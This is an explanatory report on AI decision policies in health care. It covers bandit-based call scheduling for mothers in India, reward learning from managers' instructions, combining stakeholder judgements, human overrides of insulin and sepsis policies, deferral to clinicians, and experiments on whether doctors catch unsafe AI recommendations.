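There were too few past calls to estimate these chances for each woman separately. In the first large field study, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues therefore sorted women into 40 groups with similar listening patterns, using registration details such as age, education and who owned the phone. Each group had two states, so there were only 80 possible index values.

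ARMMAN's staff influenced the policy mainly through its definitions and limits. They set the 30-second threshold, and they discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change, so the later system allowed each woman only one call. They also helped test the software's output. But the published model still assigned a reward of 1 to every listening woman, whatever her circumstances.

### Gains in listening

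Mate and colleagues studied 23,003 women for seven weeks. One group received no extra calls, a second received calls chosen by the bandit, and a third received the same number of calls in a fixed order. They counted *engagement drops*, roughly the weeks in which women who had listened at the start no longer did. The bandit group had 32 per cent fewer than the group without extra calls (p = 0.044, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect).

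The comparison with the fixed order is a better test of the policy because both groups received the same number of calls. The bandit group had 28 per cent fewer drops than the fixed-order group, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fixed order did little better than no calls. The results suggest that choosing whom to call matters, but this one comparison isn't conclusive.

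A second trial tested a new way of training the policy on 9,000 women, split into three equal groups. The older method predicted each woman's listening as accurately as possible and then ranked the women. *Decision-focused learning* instead adjusts the predictions to produce the call list with the best estimated result, even if some predictions become less accurate. Health workers made 300 calls a week in each treated group for six weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. According to Verma and colleagues' figures, the new method prevented 560 of these and the older one 181. That is about one extra week of listening for every three calls under the new method, and one for every ten under the old.

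ARMMAN had begun using SAHELI in April 2022, and later adopted the decision-focused version. The project ended in the summer of 2025.

### Changes in health behaviour

More listening is only a proxy for better health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) reported some early evidence that the calls also changed behaviour. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, judged that evidence inconclusive, partly because the treated group included women who never answered the call.

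Their own trial had 34,453 women, who registered in three monthly cohorts at the end of 2023. Average listening rose by 3.6 per cent among the women selected for calls and fell by 8.5 per cent among similar women in the control group. Health workers later surveyed 701 treated women and 850 controls who had given birth after the calls, without knowing which group each woman was in. The main results cover the first two cohorts.

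| Survey question | Control | Called | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Reported a birth weight of 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present calcium, iron and birth weight as statistically significant improvements, although the iron result misses the usual threshold. The birth-weight result is poor evidence of better knowledge, which is how they interpret it, because the scoring counted only a weight of 2.5 or more as correct. A mother who accurately reported a smaller baby was marked wrong. About 99 per cent of women in both groups said they knew the weight. The difference in scores may reflect heavier babies, a difference between the groups or chance.

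There are other reasons for caution. The survey produced 22 comparisons, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls had no effect. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to listening already being high in that cohort. The treated group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77 per cent of those selected, while the control group included women whether or not they would have answered. Women who answer calls may also be more likely to take supplements. The researchers matched the groups on the Whittle index, but this may not remove that difference.

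The evidence that SAHELI increased listening is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed health behaviour. The calcium result is encouraging and worth replicating, but it is self-reported, and the trial did not measure the mothers' later health.

### Learning a reward from a manager's instruction

In interviews, ARMMAN's staff told researchers that the policy, which rewarded every listening woman equally, gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. Those at lower risk often had other sources of help. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this with a method called WHIRL, described in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*.

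WHIRL uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain a set of decisions. Normally an expert has to demonstrate the right decisions, but nobody can do that for thousands of women every week, so WHIRL takes one instruction about the whole population, such as moving calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3. The risk score gives a woman one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone.

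The software takes ten weeks of past calls and randomly reassigns them to fit the instruction. It then adjusts each woman's reward until the bandit algorithm would probably have made the reassigned calls. The software tests the new rewards in a simulation, and the service call manager sees who would gain and lose calls. The manager can then accept the rewards or give another instruction.

Jain and colleagues compared WHIRL with a reward they wrote by hand, using data on 2,127 women. The hand-written reward was the same for low-risk women whether or not they listened, so calling them gained nothing. Although this looked sensible, it left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call, compared with seven under WHIRL.

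Moving calls to women in greater need did not always increase their listening by much. One instruction gave women who did not speak Marathi 16 per cent more calls, but their listening rose by only 0.4 per cent. Another moved calls to the women who respond most to them, and their listening rose by 11 per cent. A manager may still prefer to call those in greater need, but should know that their listening may rise very little.

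WHIRL can learn a mistaken instruction as accurately as a good one. Many different rewards can explain the same calls, so a high reward does not measure how much a woman's health matters. The method had not been deployed when the paper was published, and its results come from simulations.

### From plain language to code

An instruction to WHIRL must still specify which groups lose calls and which gain them. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that accepts instructions written as ordinary sentences. One example asks it to "slightly focus on the oldest" while still giving everyone priority.

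A language model receives the sentence and a list of 43 facts recorded about each woman, and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each function, simulates the policy, and reports how much of the listening comes from each age, income and education group. The language model then chooses the function that best fits the sentence and uses it as the starting point for another round.

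Behari and colleagues tested 16 instructions in simulation, using data on 7,668 women. They scored each policy on a scale where calling women at random scores 0 and a policy trained on a human-written reward for the same goal scores 1. The average score was 0.93, or 0.87 without the simulation step, compared with 0.57 for SAHELI's usual reward.

The human-written rewards are open to question. For the goal of favouring older women, the researchers' version gave 2.1 points for a listening week by one of the oldest women and 0.1 for anyone else's, 21 times as much. The language model's final version gave 1.2 points and 1 point. If a manager wanted only a slight preference, the language model's version seems closer, yet it was scored against the researchers' version as the right answer.

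Vague instructions caused worse errors. By "technically challenged" women, the researchers meant those whose husband or family owned the phone. The language model first added illiteracy and a preference for evening calls, then limited the group to women whose husbands owned the phone and who had registered through certain organisations. The model was an early version of Google's Gemini Pro. Today's much stronger models might interpret such instructions better, but a manager would still need to specify which women they meant.

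### When judgements conflict

If several people supply the judgements, each of these methods can produce several rewards, which somebody then has to combine. In a hypothetical case, a programme manager, a health worker and a mothers' representative score three calling plans out of 10. Plan A is to call the women most likely to respond, plan B is to spread the calls evenly, and plan C is to call those at highest risk.

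| Plan | Manager | Health worker | Mothers' representative | Average | First choices | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging the scores selects plan A, a majority vote selects C, and choosing the plan with the best lowest score selects B. The scores are the same in all three cases, so who gets the calls depends only on the rule used to combine them.

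Averaging the scores reflects how strongly people feel, but it rewards exaggeration. The mothers' representative could make C win by scoring A at 0 and C at 10. A vote is harder to distort this way but ignores strength of feeling, so two people with a mild preference can outvote one with a great deal at stake. Choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest avoids sacrificing one party, but it lets a single person block a plan that everyone else wants.

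Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) applied such rules to rewards written by a language model in *Balancing Act*. They found that the Decision-Language Model, when asked to favour two groups at once, sometimes chose a reward that helped one and harmed the other, even when a better reward for both was available. Their system scores every candidate reward against each request, then applies a rule the user selects: highest total, highest product or highest minimum. In the example above, the product rule would select plan B, which scores 125 against 120 for A and 49 for C.

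All three rules did better than the Decision-Language Model in simulation. Users could also ask the system to protect groups that the instruction did not mention, which cut unintended shifts in who benefited by about two thirds without reducing the gain for the favoured groups. But the "voters" in this system are the clauses of one instruction, not people. Verma and colleagues suggest extending it to several users, who might disagree in less orderly ways.

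*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was an early study that combined the views of real stakeholders, in this case those of a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients and the system combined the rankings by a Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Building a separate model for each person keeps disagreements visible, whereas pooling everyone's choices in one Bradley-Terry model can make a minority's view look like random error.

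Stakeholders' judgements don't always need to be combined. Patients can have separate drug policies if their choices don't affect one another, and an outreach programme can use different rewards in different regions. Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to want different things. Within one region, a programme could also reserve half of its calls for high-risk women and have the bandit allocate the rest, though people would still have to agree on the split. The chosen rule belongs in the Reward Report beside the weights.

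### Whose judgements were they?

Most of these studies did not ask the people whom the policy would affect.

| Study | Who supplied the judgements | Were patients or mothers asked about the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | A language model reading doctors' notes; three clinicians checked a sample | No |
| Zhong and Wang | Simulated patients | No |
| Jain and colleagues | ARMMAN staff | No |
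| Behari and colleagues | Researchers, with advice from ARMMAN | No |
| Verma and colleagues | Researchers, through standard test instructions | No |

*WeBuildAI* came closer to consulting the people affected by including the organisations that received food. The kidney study asked members of the public, who might one day need a transplant but were not choosing as patients. In SAHELI, mothers consented to the messages and calls, and some answered questions about their health, but the published studies do not report that anyone asked them what the calls should achieve.

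ARMMAN's staff know a great deal about these women, and their objection to the equal reward was sound. Mothers could still tell them things that the listening data do not show. A woman who shares her husband's phone may miss messages because he has it at work, and a reminder to listen will not help her. Others may want advice at a particular stage of pregnancy instead of encouragement every few months. Women in the programme could already request a call for free by ringing and hanging up. Those requests would be a simple place to start, although they would miss women who cannot get to a phone.

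## How a human override works

Even a reward function that everyone accepts will sometimes produce the wrong action for a particular person. An override lets someone reject or replace that action. Overrides differ in who acts, what they know and how long they have to decide.

| Form | Who acts | What they know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A doctor or official, whose consent the action needs | The proposed action, the record and the person in front of them | Before anything happens |
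| Veto during a delay | A supervisor, who can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead | An alert, plus whatever they can check in time | Within a set period, from seconds to days |
| Substitution | A doctor or official, who puts another action in its place | The same as for approval, plus a view of what would be better | Before the action |
| Choice from a set | A clinician or patient | A list of actions that the policy rates as nearly equal, plus facts missing from the state | Before the action |
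| Fixed safety limits | Designers, whose limits the software then applies | What is safe for most people, but nothing about this case | Long in advance, with instant effect |
| Suspension | A user, clinician or manager, who switches the policy off | A fault, or a run of bad actions | At any time, if something else can take over |

Approval and veto have opposite results when nobody responds. If a doctor on a busy night shift misses a request for approval, the patient waits for treatment, whereas under a veto system the patient gets the dose, right or wrong. The safer default depends on whether delay or error does more harm, so a hospital might reasonably use approval for one drug and a veto for another.

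### Closed-loop insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes use several of these forms every day. Their closed-loop systems, or artificial pancreases, use an algorithm to link a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. The common algorithms are engineered controllers rather than policies learned by reinforcement learning, but they are still sequential decision policies because each dose changes the glucose level that the next dose depends on. Commercial systems are "hybrid" because, according to *Fully closed-loop systems*, all of them still need users to enter their meals for the best results.

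Much of the safety of automated insulin delivery comes from fixed limits. In the trial of children and adolescents described in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the software capped the rate of insulin and stopped delivery when the sensor read 4.3 mmol/L or less, or when glucose was falling fast. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* notes that such limits can also stop the algorithm from giving enough insulin during an illness or after a high-fat meal. Users then add doses by hand and may add too much.

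Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026), in *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, interviewed five people in Norway who exercised regularly and used the same model of insulin pump. Users are supposed to raise the glucose target an hour or two before exercise, so that less insulin is active when they start. One participant objected that nobody visiting a friend plans the bike ride home an hour ahead. Some wanted more insulin than the pump would deliver, and one would have signed a document accepting responsibility for it. Another started a more active job and had low glucose at least three or four times a day, because the pump had adapted to a less active life. The health service advised using manual mode until the pump adjusted, which can be difficult for people used to automatic mode.

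Five volunteers can show what kinds of problem occur, but not how common they are. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* reports a rather different pattern among young users of another system, Omnipod 5, who rarely suspended the policy but regularly gave themselves doses alongside it. Over three months, they kept the system in automated mode for a median of 97 per cent of the time. They also gave themselves a median of 4.7 doses a day, and rejected the dose calculator's suggestion only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, depending on age group.

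An override can also come too late. Insulin keeps working after a pump delivers it, even if the user then suspends the pump. The UK hospital guidelines *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warn against treating low glucose only by suspending the pump, because this works too slowly. A patient with low glucose who can manage their own pump needs 15 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate.

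Suspending automatic control also requires a good fallback. When a closed-loop system fails, it returns to an insulin rate that the user set earlier. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* points out that a wrong rate can then cause persistently high or low glucose. Someone whose pump has run automatically for a year may not have checked that rate in months. Users also need to know which mode the system is in. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists a clear display of the mode among its requirements, along with the ability to stop automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes.

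### The combined policy

Patients receive the result of the policy and the override together. Suppose that in state s the policy selects action a with probability p(a|s). A person rejects that action with probability h(s,a). After a rejection, the person chooses action a with probability m(a|s). The probability that the patient receives a is then

P(a|s) = p(a|s) × (1 − h(s,a)) + m(a|s) × Σ_b p(b|s) h(s,b)

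The first term covers the cases where the policy selects a and the person accepts it. The sum covers the rejections of every action b, and m(a|s) is the share of those rejections that end in a. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the person's replacement doesn't depend on which action they rejected.

In a hypothetical sepsis unit, 70 per cent of the policy's recommendations are for large fluid doses and 30 per cent are for small ones. Doctors reject 40 per cent of the large doses and 10 per cent of the small ones, so they reject 31 per cent of all recommendations (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10).

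| Fluid dose | Policy selects | Doctors reject | Doctors' replacement | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 40% | 0% | 42% |
| Medium | 0% | – | 80% | 24.8% |
| Small | 30% | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| None | 0% | – | 20% | 6.2% |

Nearly a third of these patients receive a medium dose or no dose, neither of which the policy ever selects. An evaluation of the policy alone would estimate outcomes if 70 per cent of patients got a large dose and 30 per cent a small one, and would give no information about the treatments doctors substitute.

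Even the combined percentages are not enough to predict outcomes. Doctors who reject large doses for patients with a heart condition that the policy's state omits could produce the same table as doctors who reject 40 per cent of large doses at random. The first group's rejections would probably save lives, while random rejections might cause deaths. An evaluation therefore has to observe the doctors using the policy.

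The formula also covers other forms of override. A fixed limit sets h to 1 for every action beyond it. Suspension sets h to 1 for all actions, leaving only m. If a veto period is too short for anyone to check the case, h is close to 0 and the combined policy is practically the same as the automated one. When a pump refuses a user's extra dose, the roles are reversed and the software overrides the person. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies this arrangement in chess, with a limit on how often the software may step in.

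### Overrides over several steps

The standard calculation of an action's return assumes that the policy will also choose every later action. If a person may override some of those actions, the calculated return can be wrong even when the policy's model of the patient is perfect.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives a small mathematical example in which advice that is only partly followed can be worse than no advice. In healthcare terms, a doctor's usual treatment has a return of 0.50. An algorithm recommends a new treatment with a return of 0.55, provided that the right follow-up comes next. The doctor is not used to the new treatment and, out of habit, would choose a harmful follow-up. With a discount factor of 0.5, a doctor who follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time gets a return of 0.455, which is lower than that of either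 the usual treatment or the algorithm alone. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95 per cent of recommendations.

The result reverses if the doctor's habitual follow-up is better than the algorithm's. Following 90 per cent of recommendations then gives a return of 0.635, which is better than either the doctor or the algorithm achieves alone. The example proves that a good policy and a competent doctor can make a bad combination, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the loss has no upper bound when people follow only some of the recommendations. The example does not show which case is more common in hospitals.

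Their remedy is to calculate the best advice for someone who will follow it only part of the time. This can never do worse than current practice on average, because the software can always recommend current practice. But the method needs an estimate of how often people follow the advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) builds that estimate into reinforcement learning for settings whose dynamics are unknown. With this method, the software may also withhold the treatment it rates highest because it predicts that the doctor will mishandle the next step. A doctor who doesn't know this could mistake the advice for a judgement about the patient.

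After an override, the policy usually resumes control and may counteract what the person has just done. According to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, Control-IQ, another insulin system, does not recognise when someone has eaten sugar to treat low glucose, so it may respond to the resulting rise with more insulin. The guidance suggests switching to the system's sleep mode, which turns off automatic corrections. Hjortdahl and colleagues describe a related problem in which some users avoid an unwanted dose by not entering carbohydrates in the pump, which then calculates later doses from false information.

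Late overrides are even harder when the person takes over a case they have not been managing. A doctor who rejects the fourth dose of fluid recommended by a sepsis policy cannot remove the fluid that the first three left in the patient's lungs. A smaller first dose may have been the best treatment, but it is too late to give one.

### Choosing from near-equivalent actions

If a policy offers a list of acceptable actions, the doctor has some control without having to reject a recommendation. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) trained a sepsis policy to list every dose combination with an expected return close to the highest. The doctor or patient can then choose among them based on factors that aren't part of the reward, such as side effects.

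Tang and colleagues build the list of actions a doctor can choose from by rating each action on the assumption that the worst permitted choice will follow at every later step. This keeps the total loss within a set margin, although their proof covers only problems where a patient never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative. A simpler method is to list every action within, say, 5 per cent of the best one, but this assumes that the best actions will follow, and the doctor will choose from a list at every step. If each choice gives up 5 per cent of the remaining expected return, 12 choices over 48 hours could leave only 54 per cent of the original expected return (0.95 to the power of 12).

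Tang and colleagues tested the method on the records of 20,940 patients. With a 5 per cent margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable action. Many lists grouped similar amounts of fluid, as a doctor might expect. However, some lists included very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment at all. They suggest that these patients were so ill that neither choice made much difference. Chance could also explain it, because an action could qualify if doctors had taken it as few as five times in a state. Either way, a doctor shouldn't assume the two options are interchangeable just because they appear on the same list.

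A list's value also depends on how somebody chooses from it. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) models how clinicians choose in one-off treatment decisions. Suppose a list contains treatment A, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and treatment B, with a 70 per cent chance. If clinicians choose at random, the overall chance of success is 80 per cent. If they choose A three times out of four, as they may have done in the past, it is 85 per cent. Assuming random choice therefore gives a cautious estimate, as long as clinicians do better than chance. In this framework, deferring to the clinician means offering a list of every treatment.

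### When the policy hands over

With deferral, the policy decides when to hand a decision to a person. Early methods considered each decision separately. For example, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for urinary infections that could leave the choice of antibiotic to doctors in cases they usually handle well (*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*). In a sequence of decisions, such a method can defer too late, because a patient may look well until the effects of a bad action appear.

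Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, dealt with this by comparing deferral now with deferral one step later. Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, starts with a fixed policy and with records of how experts treated patients at the site where the policy will run. It then works as follows:

1. From the records, the software estimates how patients move between states at each time step. Because these estimates are uncertain, it draws many plausible versions of them.
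2. It starts at the final step and works backwards. For each state, it calculates the expected return if the policy acts now, and the expected return if the expert acts now. Both calculations assume that the policy and the expert will share later decisions according to the deferral rule worked out so far.
3. It subtracts a cost, c, from the expert's return to account for the expert's time.
4. It counts the share of the plausible versions in which deferring now still gives the higher return.
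5. If this share is above a threshold, τ (tau), the policy defers.

In symbols, the policy defers when P(V_wait < V_defer − c) > τ. If the expert's advantage is greater than a cost c of 0.03 in 70 of 100 versions, and the threshold τ is 0.6, the policy defers. If staff are scarce and the hospital raises the cost to 0.08, the advantage may be large enough in only 30 versions, and the policy does not defer. Joshi and colleagues recommend a lower cost in intensive care than in chronic care, and want experts in the field to set it. Setting the cost is another value judgement that a stakeholder panel could review.

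The policy defers early because of the comparison with the next step. In an artificial test with eight states, the policy made mistakes in three states that led, some steps later, to a harmful one. Sequential Learning-to-Defer called the expert in those three states. A version that considered only immediate rewards called the expert only after the harm had occurred.

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Steps deferred |
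|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

Higher returns are better, though the scales differ between tests. Deferral did better than the expert alone in every row, but in the first HIV case the difference was within the range of error. No doctor took over a case in any of these tests. The diabetes "expert" was another algorithm, and the HIV "expert" was a therapy taken from guidelines or suggested by clinical collaborators. The method assumes that a person who takes over will act like the experts in the records. Those experts had often followed their patients from the start, whereas a doctor called in at step nine has to work out what the policy has already done.

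The software can help that doctor by separating uncertainty caused by having too few similar patients in the records from uncertainty caused by wide variation among such patients. More data would make the policy more reliable in the first case but not the second. At one deferral in the diabetes simulator, lack of data accounted for only about 1 per cent of the uncertainty.

Later work has relaxed several assumptions about the expert. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, base each deferral on the expert's recent results because people can become less reliable, for instance through fatigue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) replaces the fixed cost of deferral with one that depends on the queue. For example, if a policy defers 12 cases an hour to a doctor who can review 10, 16 cases are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and a new one will wait more than an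 hour and a half. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) separates asking an expert from using the answer unchanged. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) lets a model hand over parts of a sequence or everything after a chosen point.

These four methods deal with predictions and generated answers, not treatments that change a patient's next state. Combining them with Sequential Learning-to-Defer would be valuable, because the doctor a hospital policy defers to may well be tired and have a long queue.

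### Learning from overrides

Developers could also use overrides to improve the policy, since each one records that a clinician preferred one action to another. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into scores. Their proposal grew out of a working system for managing chronic disease, but they have not yet published a test of the proposed method.

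Only some causes of rejection mean that the recommendation was bad. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes, each of which calls for a different response.

| Reason for the override | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient has told the doctor that they don't take their medicine | The state |
| Clinical disagreement | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The reward |
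| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
| Local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The record of local rules |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the nurse's capability |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer the reason from patterns in their behaviour. Asking clinicians for the reason would be simpler and probably more accurate, if the question took only a second or two to answer.

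The proposal focuses on the last row. Suppose guidelines recommend a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist because they lack the confidence to prescribe it. A system that counts every override equally would learn that the drug is a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. To prevent it, they give each clinician a capability score κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 and weight that clinician's decisions by β₀ + β₁κ.

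Whether this works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose the weights count as votes, the 35 clinicians have a κ of 0.2, the other 15 have a κ of 0.9, and β₁ is 1. The drug wins by 15 to 10.5 if β₀ is 0.1, but loses by 77 to 43.5 if β₀ is 2, in which case the system learns the same mistake as before.

A more serious problem is that the system would measure clinicians' capability by how well the current reward model predicts their decisions, then use those scores to update the reward model. A specialist who is right to disagree with the system could therefore look incompetent and lose influence over it. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. This is sensible, but clinicians tend to override recommendations for unusual patients, so a difference in outcomes may reflect the patients rather than the decision.

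The system could also learn the habits of the clinicians whose decisions carry the most weight. If the most highly rated doctors in a region all prescribe a drug too readily, giving them more weight would spread the habit faster than equal weighting. Acceptances can also mislead, because a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without much thought appears to endorse every one they accept. Payment could influence the result too, because the proposed reward depends on the organisation's contract as well as on the patient. The same referral could score well under one contract and badly under another.

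Some of these mistakes would be hard to detect afterwards. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or reject the recommendation, so there is no new evidence that it should be restored. Override rates may even fall, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing low-ranked recommendations on set-aside cases and monitoring which recommendations the system has stopped making. Developers could also have clinicians review each proposed change to the reward before it takes effect, so that a habit doesn't become policy without anyone deciding that it should.

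## Whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

An override protects a patient only if the doctor recognises that a recommendation is unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 intensive-care doctors could do so in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The doctors caught most of the dangerous doses but also stopped many safe ones.

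### A simulated ward round

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, simulated by a mannequin. The room had a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher acting as the nurse. The doctor assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then displayed doses that supposedly came from an AI system, and the doctor could change the prescription or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

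Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

Doctors in the study would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract reports that 92 per cent of unsafe recommendations were "rejected". This includes cases where the doctor would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would probably have stopped it. That assumption is plausible on a well-staffed ward, but the experiment recorded only the request, and an automatic pump might deliver the dose before the senior doctor replied. The 83 per cent is the better estimate of what a doctor catches alone, and at that rate about 13 of the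 76 unsafe doses would go ahead.

Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors (79 against 83 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often (70 against 28 per cent). Unsafe recommendations also prompted more requests for help than safe ones (57 against 36 per cent). A junior doctor with nobody to call at night would lose much of the protection that a second opinion provides.

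Doctors who stopped a recommended dose were sometimes still influenced by it. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, doctors changed their own vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the dose but let it go ahead.

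Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more often when the recommendation was unsafe but did not look significantly more at the explanations beside it. They also did not go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. This might be a sign of poor checking, or the doctors may have remembered enough from just examining the patient to recognise an extreme dose.

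The conditions favoured the doctors. The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors were under no time pressure, had already written down a dose of their own, and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Each patient needed only one decision, so the study cannot show whether doctors would notice a series of doses that are individually reasonable but harmful together.

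### When unsafe recommendations are rare

One in three recommendations in the simulation was unsafe, a rate no hospital would knowingly accept. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same percentages as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations (10 × 0.83) and 287 of the 990 safe ones (990 × 0.29). About 97 per cent of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

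Those stops do more good than harm if 8.3 × H is greater than 287.1 × C, where H is the harm done by an unsafe dose and C is the harm done by a needless stop. An unsafe dose therefore has to do more than about 35 times as much harm as a needless stop.

| Unsafe per 1,000 | Unsafe stopped | Safe stopped | Share of stops that are needless | Break-even ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the simulation) | 277 | 193 | 41% | 0.7 |
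| 100 | 83 | 261 | 76% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 287 | 97% | 35 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 290 | 99.7% | 349 |

A ratio of 35 is less demanding than it sounds. A large vasopressor overdose can kill, while a needless stop may take only a minute if the doctor's own plan is also sound. Several plans often are sound in sepsis, and the doctors in the simulation prescribed widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice.

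A needless stop does more harm if the policy is better than the doctor. Suppose that in a hypothetical unit, following a safe recommendation instead of the doctor's own plan lowers the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and following an unsafe one raises it by 2 points. The ratio of harm to benefit is then 20, and doctors who stop recommendations at these rates would cause more deaths than they prevent. If an unsafe recommendation raised the risk by 5 points, the ratio would be 50 and the stops would save lives on balance.

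These figures also depend on doctors staying equally alert when errors are rare, which is doubtful. A doctor who has accepted 200 sound recommendations in a row will probably examine the next one less closely. If doctors stopped only 40 per cent of unsafe doses but still stopped 29 per cent of safe ones, the break-even ratio would double to about 72.

### Less obvious errors

People are much worse at catching errors that are not extreme. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

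| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available information against it. *Augmentation or erosion* rightly warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the product was fictitious. The results still differ greatly from those of the sepsis simulation, where the doses were meant to strike most clinicians as inappropriate. A wrong mammogram rating can look reasonable. A real policy will probably make both kinds of error, and the 83 per cent applies only to the obvious ones.

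More recent trials have used language models that suggest diagnoses. These models give one-off recommendations rather than sequential policies, but doctors still have to decide whether to trust them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice containing deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model for each of six fictitious patients. About 70 per cent did so. The group given flawed advice reasoned significantly worse, so their training and freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect them.

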